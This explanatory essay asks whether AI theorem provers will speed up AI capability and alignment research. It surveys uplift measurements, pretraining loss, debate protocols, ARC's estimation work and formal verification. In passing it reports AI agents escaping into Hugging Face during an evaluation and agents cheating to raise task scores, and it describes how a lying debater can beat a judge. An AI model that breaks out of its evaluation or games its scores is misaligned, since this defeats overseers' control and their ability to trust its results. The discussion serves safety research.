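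One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Neither explanation involves a new theorem. Theorems may also have helped, but it's hard for outsiders to tell because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. But research-level theorems from AI are very unlikely to have started the acceleration, because the index began to rise faster after October 2025, when AI provers had only recently done well in a contest for school students.

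In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is accurate, the company as a whole could have gained much less. If people's own work took up half of a project's time and waiting for computers took up the other half, doing the first half 12 times faster would make the whole project only about 1.85 times faster. Even when a theorem takes only an afternoon to prove, researchers still have to wait for a training run to show whether it helps.

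For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud measured people's progress instead of relying on their impressions. They randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the stronger Fable 5, and eight hours of working time to make a program that fine-tunes a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment was a small pilot with a single task, and it compared two AI models instead of AI with no AI. The task involved coding and measurement but no proofs.

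The difference between "nearly two" and "two" had some practical importance. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

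### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI performs. In September it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers AI's share of the research, the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's share. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

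Claude led about 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

If the 26% share of work had stopped taking any human time and the rest had stayed the same, people would have finished everything about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain in speed could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other tasks, or smaller, because supervision takes time. Claude also did the rating, which is a weakness, but any bias would have to have grown enormously in six months to account for the rise from 1% to 26%.

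The amount of code has grown even faster. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026) that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone would still have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

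OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes much the same change, with researchers writing code faster and running more experiments while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI also says it has built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Patel notes that daily spending on coding agents by the heaviest tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 in a single summer. But these figures measure spending, and OpenAI cautions that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as such measures.

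*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November some OpenAI researchers were using $23,000 worth of AI a day. Agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a model after training. A month earlier, OpenAI had answered hundreds of open questions in mathematics. The model that answered them may have been different from the agents, but strength in mathematics evidently hadn't made OpenAI's systems reliable at difficult engineering.

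### The faster fall in pretraining loss

The figures so far come from tests and from records of people's work. OpenAI has also published a more basic measure, how well its models predict text at the end of pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that all developers report this measure so that they can agree on shared safety standards.

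Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how the measure works. You give the model the beginning of a passage and look up the probability it assigned to the token that actually comes next. You do this for every token, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. If the model gave one correct token a probability of 80% and the next one 20%, its log-perplexity would be

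(0.22 + 1.61) / 2 = 0.92.

OpenAI tested how well 13 models predicted a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists scores, where lower is better, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that first produced groundbreaking mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

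*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity scores. The scores fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

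Steady growth in computing power can't easily explain this. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by less than the one before, so the line should have flattened. Either OpenAI's computing power grew much faster than before, or its methods or data improved.

There are also less exciting explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the scores may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

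The scores suggest that the break in February is partly due to which models OpenAI chose to release. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, scores about the same as GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026. So OpenAI could already reach that level in early 2025 if it was willing to train and run such a large model. It then released smaller models with worse scores, which made the old trend look flatter and the new one steeper. Raschka would like to see the scores plotted against computing power, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger models.

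Mathematics could have contributed to the fall in loss, for example through a better optimizer or a better rule for setting learning rates. But the faster fall began eight months before OpenAI released most of its theorems. Raschka guesses that some of the gains come from fairly boring work, such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. According to Pachocki, the influence ran mostly the other way, with better pretraining producing a model that could do new mathematics.

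Pachocki thinks pretraining could see a rapid series of fundamental advances as soon as 2027, like the one in mathematics. His forecast is about the skill route. According to OpenAI, letting a model reason step by step before it answers makes it much better at mathematics but doesn't lower its perplexity. So any benefit to pretraining has to come through research, when a person or an AI agent uses the model to find a better way to train the next one.

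### Patel's case that mathematics is a preview

Patel makes the fullest argument for expecting this. In 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. Patel thinks the models succeeded by being extremely persistent and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields better than any person can.

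Ord objected that proof is only part of mathematics, and that there is very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find new fields. Patel accepts this but argues that if AI can solve a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, then much progress doesn't require them.

Patel also argues that well-scoped problems matter more in AI than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth much less to them than a concept like the Cartesian grid. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe makes training more efficient or produces a smarter model, and they don't need to know why. A system that tested thousands of plausible recipes would be very valuable to them, even if it never produced a deep idea.

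The transformer is Patel's main example. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already seen that attention could carry information across long passages and make training easier to split between chips. An AI that tried combinations of known ideas might have invented it before people did.

The dates make it easier to argue that an AI could have produced the transformer one year early than two. The transformer appeared in June 2017, and attention in translation systems dates from September 2014. But the transformer also uses residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, and layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network at a manageable size. The first was published in December 2015 and the second in July 2016. In June 2015, an AI would have had to invent both, which it might have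 done. By the summer of 2016, it could have combined published ideas, including a Google model that compared sentences using attention alone. Even one year would have been a large gain, since the transformer accounts for most of the measured improvement in training efficiency since 2012.

None of this would have required a proof. The smaller of the original transformers trained in 12 hours on eight chips, so an AI could have tested many designs with modest computing power. If Patel is right, AI research benefits from a prover's persistence and wide reading, and hardly at all from its theorems.

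The comparison is weakest on the cost of checking. A computer can check a finished proof in Lean cheaply, and the answer is final. Checking a training recipe requires training a model, the result is noisy, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. OpenAI's model answered 377 of the roughly 4,000 questions it tried. If ideas about training succeeded equally often and each test cost $10,000, each success would cost about $106,000, which an AI company would gladly pay. If the benefit of an idea showed up only in a $1 million run, each success would cost more than $10 million, and all 4,000 tests would cost $4 billion. Patel's argument therefore works best for improvements that show up in small models.

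In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for accelerations in public records of discoveries. By August, people were finding software security flaws much faster than before, and mathematical results somewhat faster. Optimizations, such as faster algorithms, are the closest of the three to what AI companies need, but their discovery had not accelerated dramatically. The study came out before the October results, and it covers only public discoveries, while AI companies are unlikely to publish their best training methods.

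### Tasks that nobody can grade

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) give a reason to doubt that success in mathematics will spread so easily. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

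In March 2026, METR researchers asked maintainers of software projects to review code changes that AI agents had written and that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them. An AI company that trains a model on whether tests pass may get one that is better at passing tests than at writing software people want to keep.

AI research includes tasks that are easy to grade, such as making a training script run faster. It also includes choices that are hard to grade, such as which of 50 promising experiments should get next month's computing budget, because the company sees only the results of the experiments it runs. The disagreement between Patel and the three sceptics is largely about how far AI research can advance on gradable tasks alone. METR's estimate of a doubled pace doesn't resolve that disagreement, because it measures progress on gradable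 tasks, which favour AI.

Jacob Hilton forecast such a gap in 2025, in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. Hilton thought it plausible that vastly superhuman mathematics, meaning a system that can formally prove in a couple of hours anything a human mathematician could have proved in ten years, would arrive within four to eight years. The reason given was that developers have usually needed little effort to reach superhuman performance where a computer can grade the results, as in board games. For tasks where feedback is slow and expensive, Hilton expected that companies would eventually have to collect it from the real world, which could easily take another two to five years or more.

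A reader replied that AI research might not have to wait for that. If AI became very superhuman at everything that takes little effort and few resources to check, people could use it for much of the coding and some small-scale research, and its abilities might well extend further. The reader guessed that fully automating research engineering would about triple the speed of AI progress. METR found roughly a doubling when Claude did none of Anthropic's measured work with full autonomy, although the two figures use different starting points.

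The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. The reader agreed that superhuman mathematics could precede the automation of most office jobs by several years, and agreed even more strongly that it could precede the full automation of AI research. Hilton conceded that AI research might differ from the rest of the economy, and expected AI to improve at easily checked software tasks almost as fast as at mathematics.

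Another reader went further, citing the Curry–Howard correspondence, a formal link between proofs and programs. Under it, a suitable proof that every list of numbers has a sorted version also contains a program that sorts lists. The reader concluded that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer. That may be true for programs with exact specifications. But the program in a proof can be too slow to be useful, and nobody can write down "a training recipe that makes the next model much smarter" as a statement to prove.

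### Does training on mathematics improve anything else?

Models have improved at mathematics and coding at the same time, but this alone doesn't show that one helped the other, because companies train models on both. Raschka says the method that got most of the attention in 2025 and 2026 was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a computer grades the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The method works on any task a computer can grade.

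To separate the two explanations, researchers can train a model only on mathematics and test it on something else. Yang Chen and colleagues at Nvidia did this in *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025). They used two models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the models' scores on the 2025 AIME, an American school contest, by 14.6 and 17.2 percentage points. It also raised their scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, by 6.8 and 5.8 points, although this stage of training included no programming.

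Training on mathematics substantially improved the models' coding. But Chen and colleagues then trained the models on code, which raised their coding scores further with little or no loss in mathematics. A company that wants a model that codes better can train it on code directly, so the extra benefit of mathematics is smaller than the gains from mathematics training suggest.

Whether gains in mathematics transfer to other subjects also depends on how a model learns it. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 open models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other subjects. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on mathematics in two ways. Reinforcement learning produced gains that transferred well to other tasks, while imitating worked solutions often made the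 model worse at them. Hilton had expected developers to improve models' mathematics through reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems, which is the more favourable case for transfer.

Transfer also seems to depend on the subject. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues tested six areas in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they practised on other areas, but they needed direct practice to improve much at logic puzzles, simulation or reading tables. The researchers suggest this is because the models had seen more mathematics, code and science in pretraining. If so, practice on mathematics partly draws out abilities that a model already has. It would then teach a model to choose experiments only if the pretraining data contained a lot of good judgement about experiments, which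 researchers seldom write down.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with random rewards. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points when the rewards went to correct answers. Since random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, they seem to have strengthened a habit the model already had, of working through problems by writing out code. They often did nothing for models from other families. Nvidia's two models were also built on Qwen, so some of their gain in coding may also come from strengthening existing habits.

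These models were much smaller and weaker than the provers of 2026, and the tests mostly consist of short problems with definite answers. Epoch AI offers a less direct comparison that includes the leading models. Three of its four measures of AI capability began to rise faster when companies started relying heavily on reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, kept rising at the same rate. In that test, a model writes machine-learning code for unusual problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress there did not speed up because recent training has not focused on such conditions. The test resembles a small piece of AI research, so the result counts against the strongest form of the skill route, in which training on easily graded problems speeds up everything else. But WeirdML scores still rose, and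 an agent inside an AI company gets far more than five attempts.

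## Which alignment research is waiting for proofs

Developers can improve a model by trial and error, but alignment researchers can't always do so, because the failures that worry them most may be very rare or may appear only when the input doesn't look like a test. For such failures, a theorem that covered every case would be more useful than any experiment. If somebody can state that theorem, the product route has a better chance in alignment than in the rest of AI research.

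### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to calculate how often a network will do something catastrophic without waiting for it to happen. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The risk is then 10⁻¹⁸. You would need about 10¹⁸ random tests to see the catastrophe once, but only about three million to estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them.

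Sometimes you can avoid testing. A common kind of neuron passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If the inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, calculus gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average to within about 1% by testing would take roughly 21,000 random inputs.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of whole networks with random weights. They started with inputs that follow a bell curve and calculated, layer by layer, the average of each neuron's values, how the values vary together and how far they depart from a bell curve. They proved that, for networks n neurons wide, this method reaches a given high accuracy in about 1/n as many steps as running random inputs through the network.

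In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions of the method beat random testing by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, still far fewer than GPT-3's 96 layers, the most elaborate version did worse than random testing. The method did especially well on rare events. In four-layer networks, its error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than random testing could detect with the same amount of compute.

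The theorem covers only untrained networks with random weights and inputs that follow a bell curve. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the theorem to the base case of a proof by induction, because training starts from random weights. The missing "inductive step" would update the estimate each time training changes the weights.

ARC would like to prove a much more general result, that for any training procedure there is a second procedure that tracks the training, uses about as much compute, and produces an explanation of the network. The explanation should allow estimates of the network's behaviour at least as accurate as those from random tests using the same compute. A developer could then calculate a model's rare failures by roughly doubling the compute it spends on the model.

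The statement also requires the estimate to be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not managed to define, so nobody can yet give a prover the full statement. Roughly, a mechanistic method never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes 30 yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 on all 100 combinations you try. A random test would put the average output near 1. A mechanistic method with no structural reason to expect anything but 0 elsewhere would put it at 100/2³⁰, or about one in ten million. This caution makes sense if training may have taught the network to look good in tests.

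The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would also need a way to handle real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, and a mathematical function that scores a model's behaviour. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the researcher Mike Winer calls the scoring function the most neglected part of the plan.

Paul Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that its researchers already use AI extensively, and the centre is hiring someone to automate more of the work. The acknowledgements in Wu and colleagues' paper thank people but no AI system, so it's hard to tell how much AI contributed to the theorem. A prover would be well suited to extending the theorem to other kinds of network. A system like AlphaEvolve would be suited to improving the algorithms, because anyone can score them automatically. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*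 offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms.

### From interactive proofs to debate

In the 1980s computer scientists asked what a weak computer could learn from a powerful one that might give false answers. In an interactive proof, the weak computer, called the verifier, sends random questions to the powerful one, called the prover, and checks whether the answers are consistent. In 1990 Adi Shamir built on work by Carsten Lund and colleagues to prove that a verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

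Suppose the prover adds up x + y − xy over all four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1, and claims that the total is 3. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x, and an honest prover answers x + 1. This gives 1 when x = 0 and 2 when x = 1, which add up to 3 as claimed. The verifier then picks a random value, say x = 17, and evaluates the original formula at y = 0 and y = 1. The results, 17 and 1, add up to 18, which matches x + 1. A prover who claimed a total of 4 would have to send the formula for a different straight line. Two different lines meet at one point at most, so a random x would almost certainly expose the lie. With 100 variables, the verifier needs about 100 rounds instead of 2¹⁰⁰ additions.

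In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed giving the verifier's role to a person. In *AI safety via debate*, two AI systems defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments until the dispute is reduced to a claim simple enough for the person to judge. They proved that if both systems play perfectly, a judge with limited time can decide any question in PSPACE.

Their proof has more in common with a 1981 theory of contests between all-powerful players than with Shamir's proof. Shamir's method needs a formula that also accepts numbers such as 17 in place of yes or no, and people cannot judge a claim whose truth value is 17. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) remark in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that using such methods with human judges would essentially mean reading the code behind human judgement.

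Real AI systems don't debate perfectly, and in 2020 Beth Barnes described how this lets a liar win. Suppose the question is whether a 600-digit number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but neither debater can find its factors. Alice lies and says it is prime. She divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows at least one claim is false but not which, so he will probably attack a true one and lose. A 2024 protocol avoided the problem by making debaters write out their whole argument, but this brings back most of the work that debate was meant to save.

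*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the savings. Bob now only has to estimate the probability that each of Alice's smaller claims is true. Alice picks one, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If just one of the ten ranges contains a factor, Bob can give each range a 10% chance of containing it. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably find an estimate that is far off, and she gets little reward.

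The theorem is that an honest Alice can win, and that Bob can on average beat a dishonest one without using much more computing than she does. But an honest Alice must know whether every smaller claim that might come up is true, and her argument must be stable. This means that if each smaller claim has a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose we conclude that a drug works if most studies find that it does, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of 100 claims to be true, ρ is 100.

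These conditions get more demanding as the debate goes deeper. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the theorem guarantees that Alice answers 95% of questions correctly only if each condition holds for all but about two questions in a million. The proved limit on Bob's computing also grows fast with the number of smaller claims at each level. Going from two claims to ten multiplies it by about 84 million, although real debates may need far less computing.

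The original theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the probability that a claim is true given the others, rather than its overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and repaired the definition. The corrected version came out in July 2026, 13 months after the original.

In October, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol. Alice states which of her smaller claims are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case she loses, or picks a claim at random to examine. If she says that two thirds of the studies support the drug when at most half do, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as support don't support it, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one that doesn't. Over five levels, he has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, and about 4,700 debates would give him a 99%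 chance. For comparison, if each claim rests on 99 smaller ones, the bottom level has about 9.5 billion claims.

| Result | Assumptions about the AI | Assumptions about the judge or question |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive proofs (1990) | One prover with unlimited computing | The verifier has an explicit formula |
| Debate (2018) | Two perfect players with unlimited computing | People judge the simplest claims correctly |
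| Full written argument (2024) | Limited computing, but Alice can write everything out | The whole argument is short enough to write |
| Prover–estimator (2025) | An honest Alice knows every smaller answer; Bob may need more computing than Alice | A stable argument exists |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | An honest Alice knows every smaller answer; Bob can measure sensitivity | A stable argument exists |

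Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. A stronger prover can't overcome that limit, so somebody has to find a realistic assumption about human judgement that a protocol can exploit.

Even in a perfect protocol, an honest winning strategy is no help if training doesn't find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of this research. The judge may also be too weak. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a study in which weak language models could judge strong ones in some settings, but not when the gap in ability was too large.

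### Why training picks one solution over another

Singular learning theory, the most purely mathematical of these research lines, is the study of which of many possible networks training will favour. Sumio Watanabe developed it from the late 1990s. He used a theorem about sharp points and crossings in geometric shapes, which Heisuke Hironaka had published in 1964 without statistics in mind.

The theory measures how much room there is around a good solution. Suppose that a network has one weight, w, and that its error is w². The error stays below 10⁻⁸ as long as w is within 0.0001 of zero. If the error is w⁴ instead, w can be anywhere within 0.01, so there is 100 times as much room. The learning coefficient, λ, is 1/2 in the first example and 1/4 in the second, and a lower value means more room. For an idealised learner that weighs all possible networks by probability, Watanabe showed that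 the best solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n,

where n is the number of training examples and L is the average error. With little data, a solution with a low λ can win even if it makes more errors. As n grows, the learner may switch abruptly to a more accurate and complicated one.

This matters for alignment because "be honest" and "say what the graders want to hear" may produce the same errors on the training data. The coefficient would then determine which one is learned. Alignment researchers would like a theorem that predicts from the data which solution training will produce and how that solution will behave in new situations. But Watanabe's results assume the idealised learner, while developers use variants of gradient descent. Nobody can yet recognise the honest and dishonest solutions in a large model's weights, let alone compare their coefficients.

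So far the field has made more progress by measuring than by proving. Timaeus, a nonprofit, estimates the coefficient during training and has used it to find distinct stages in how small language models learn. Simon Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper, *You Are What You Eat*, that alignment depends on understanding how data shapes a network's internal structure. AI provers could help extend Watanabe's theorems to real training methods, but they have not produced a well-known result in the field.

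### What a proof of correctness costs

Formal verification checks a program by comparing a mathematical description of its behavior with its specification. Unlike a test, a proof that the two agree covers every possible input.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls what other programs can access. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that designing and writing its 8,700 lines of code took about two person-years. Proving the code correct took about 20 person-years, including nine for developing tools, and the proof ran to some 200,000 lines. They estimated that proving another, similar kernel correct would take six person-years. The proof assumed that the hardware worked and, at first, that the compiler translated the code correctly.

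AI is making such proofs much easier to produce. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny problems, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. In early 2026 Kim Morrison used Claude to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and prove that decompressing a compressed file returns the original.

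If AI had done all of the proving for seL4, about two person-years of design and programming would have remained, plus roughly four months of writing the specification. With proving automated, verification could become normal for software that confines an AI system, such as the barriers between an agent and the rest of a company's network. One property to verify, "a program in this compartment can't write to memory outside it", can be stated precisely without mentioning human values. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Verified barriers could make that kind of escape harder, but they can't stop an agent from misusing access it is allowed to have.

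Proving things about the AI model itself is much harder, because a neural network has no readable design to compare with a specification. The Alignment Research Center has described its work as an attempt to combine formal verification with the study of networks' inner workings. A study listed by the training programme MATS tried this by proving how well small networks perform. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and small, patternless errors added up until they spoiled the result.

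### Writing down what "safe" means

If you ask for a sorting program and specify only that the output must be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. You can fix that by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. But nobody knows how to complete the list of requirements for an AI that gives advice, writes contracts and sends email. Winer notes that nobody has captured morality in a short set of mathematical rules, and adds a subtler difficulty. An AI should do what its user will eventually judge to be good, but it should not win that approval by influencing the user's judgement.

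Advocates of proved guarantees reply that a specification can rule out particular disasters without defining everything good. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed combining a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of what must not happen there, and a program that checks proofs. An untrusted AI could suggest any action, but a gatekeeper would carry it out only given a valid proof that the action met the specification or that its risk was below an agreed limit. Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK research agency ARIA to test this approach in areas such as electricity supply.

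British rules give the power grid a clear specification by requiring its frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz except in unusual circumstances. But a useful safety proof also needs an accurate model of what can go wrong. On August 9, 2019, a wind farm and a gas power station failed almost simultaneously after a lightning strike. The grid operator had about 1,000 megawatts in reserve, enough to cover the largest single failure it had planned for, but the grid lost more than that. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and about a million customers lost power. A proof that the grid could survive any loss of up to 1,000 megawatts would still have been valid, but it would not have prevented the blackout.

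The advocates accept that models of the world can be wrong, and want people to write them cautiously, include uncertainty and open them to inspection. They also note that engineers already rely on such models for bridges and aircraft. This is a good answer for a power grid, where physics limits what can happen, but a weaker one for an assistant that talks to people, because whether a sentence informs or manipulates someone depends on the person and the situation.

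AI progress has already changed the British programme. In late 2025 ARIA dropped a plan to fund a new organisation that would build specialised AI for it, because general-purpose AI was becoming capable enough at mathematics. ARIA put more emphasis on tools for writing and checking models and specifications, since this work is likely to become the main difficulty once proofs are easy to produce.

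### Does alignment gain more than capability research?

Jacob Hilton of ARC argues in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* that mathematical AI would favour defensive work such as formal verification more than most technology does. Hilton also said in 2025 that such AI was already helping with alignment theory. Alignment theorists will probably gain more than the people who train models, because nobody can safely experiment by letting a superhuman AI try to take over.

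Suppose, for illustration, that alignment theorists spend 40% of their time on proofs and a training team spends 3%. If proofs took no time, the theorists would work 1.67 times as fast and the training team 1.03 times. But most alignment research isn't theory. If theory made up a tenth of it, the whole field would produce only about 7% more.

The benefits may also extend beyond alignment. One reader of Hilton's essay hoped that superhuman mathematics would produce a theory of deep learning, which would let people design better networks from principles. Debate also has uses outside alignment. Li and colleagues note that developers have used a similar method in large-scale training for mathematics, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises that criticism.

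Another reader objected that mathematicians often get stuck on what to prove, not on how to prove it. The recent history of alignment theory largely supports this. ARC once hoped to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, but Winer writes that nobody has managed to turn this goal into a well-defined conjecture.

ARC has also had to rethink what it wants to explain, which improved its plan without a new proof. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi asked how an explanation should treat a fact such as "Obama" often following "Barack", which a network can only learn from data. An explanation that takes such facts as given might also take as given that the model always behaves well, which is the claim in doubt. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now wants to take only simple facts about the outside data as given and to explain everything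 the network computes. He thinks this makes the plan bolder and easier to disprove.

Still, provers can help researchers choose definitions faster. If a definition is bad, its consequences are often false or trivial, and a prover can show this in hours. Checking the original prover–estimator theorem in Lean would have exposed the mistake, perhaps within days of publication. Researchers could also try dozens of versions of a conjecture and keep those that yield nontrivial results. They would still have to judge which version describes real models, because proving more theorems can't settle that.

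Much of AI's help with alignment doesn't involve proofs. Anthropic found that AI agents, by running experiments, could reduce common failures such as deception and flattery more effectively than methods based on experienced researchers' ideas. In another post on its automated researchers, Anthropic says that handing over well-specified problems would free people for vaguer ones that need human judgement. Specification is a problem for the agents too. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that agents at the research organisation Arcadia Impact sometimes cheated to raise their scores, and often improved a number while missing the purpose of the task.

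Christiano thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If AI provers doubled the chance of success and the benefit grew in proportion, the risk would fall by another 0.4 percentage points, to 19.2%. That would be a lot for one small organisation to achieve, but most of the risk would remain.

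## Putting the delays into a model of takeoff

Even if proofs were instant, alignment theorists would still have most of their work to do. The same arithmetic applies to the whole path from an open question to a common tool. Suppose, for illustration, that this path takes 40 years: 5 for proof, 20 for matching, 10 for engineering and 5 for adoption. If AI made proof instant, 35 years would remain. If AI made both proof and matching 20 times as fast, those two stages would take 1.25 years instead of 25, and the total would fall to 16.25 years.

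To generalise, let p be the share of the total time that AI speeds up, and s the factor by which it does so. The rest of the path still takes the share 1 − p, while the faster part shrinks to p/s. The whole path therefore becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program if many of its steps must run in order. In the example p is 25/40 and s is 20, so the whole path becomes 2.46 times as fast. Even an infinite s would give only 2.67, because the 15 years of engineering and adoption would remain. To bring the total down to three years, AI would also have to make those two stages almost nine times as fast.

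Fifteen years is far too long an estimate of the delay for AI developers. In the five machine learning cases, the step from a research paper to a large model took nine months to about four years, so the outcome for AI depends heavily on how fast matching can get.

### More theorems against long waits

A long average lag matters less if there are enough theorems, because a few will always find a use early. Suppose that every theorem destined to be useful has the same chance of finding its first use in each year after publication. If the average wait is μ years, the share that finds a use within T years is

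1 − e^(−T/μ).

The table applies this to a takeoff that ends in three years. The middle column covers theorems already available, and the last covers theorems published at a steady rate over the three years, which have less time to be put to use.

| Average wait | Used in time, if available now | Used in time, if published steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 14% | 7% |
| 6.66 years | 36% | 19% |
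| 1 year | 95% | 68% |

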